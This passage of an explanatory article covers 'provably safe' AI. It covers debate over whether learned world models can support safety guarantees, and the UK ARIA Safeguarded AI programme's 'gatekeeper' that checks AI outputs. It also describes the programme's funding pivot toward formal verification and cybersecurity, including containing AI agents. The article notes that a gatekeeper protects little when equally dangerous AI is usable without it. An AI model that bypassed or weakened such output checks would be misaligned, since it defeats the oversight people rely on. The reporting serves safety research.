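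Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on identifying threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reply for a model that people can read, but for a black-box simulator the explicit assumption is just that the network is accurate, which gives a regulator little to examine.

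Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. The latest plan of the largest programme described here is consistent with that division. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

### ARIA changes course

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and led it for almost three years before handing over to her in 2026. Its original goal, set out in a thesis from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. By April 2025, nine teams were working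 on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the programme's machine-learning work. In November 2025 it cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default", and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. He said his conviction in the programme's vision had not changed.

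ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, although the existing projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had been designed on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use equally dangerous AI without it.

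In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for formal modelling and verification. The stated reasons are that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason is that learned world models had failed. The cancelled award was for adapting AI systems to the programme's tools, not for testing whether latent models like Dreamer's can support proofs. The decision is therefore not evidence for or against the argument above.

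The new plan avoids much of the difficulty by starting with cybersecurity. A program's code and the rules of its programming language already describe most of what a verifier needs to know, so it doesn't need a model learned from images. The remaining assumptions concern the hardware and what an attacker can do. In an earlier US programme, verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the human labour of writing proofs, which AI can now reduce.

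ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep raising their ambitions as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

The modelling tools are meant to cover much more than software. Ammann wants them to represent random events and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, and to describe systems that include neural networks. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the theory teams' ultimate goal as modelling a wide range of domains by sound over-approximation. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its later targets include power grids and medical devices, where the model again has to match physical behaviour. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of climate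 and epidemics, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.
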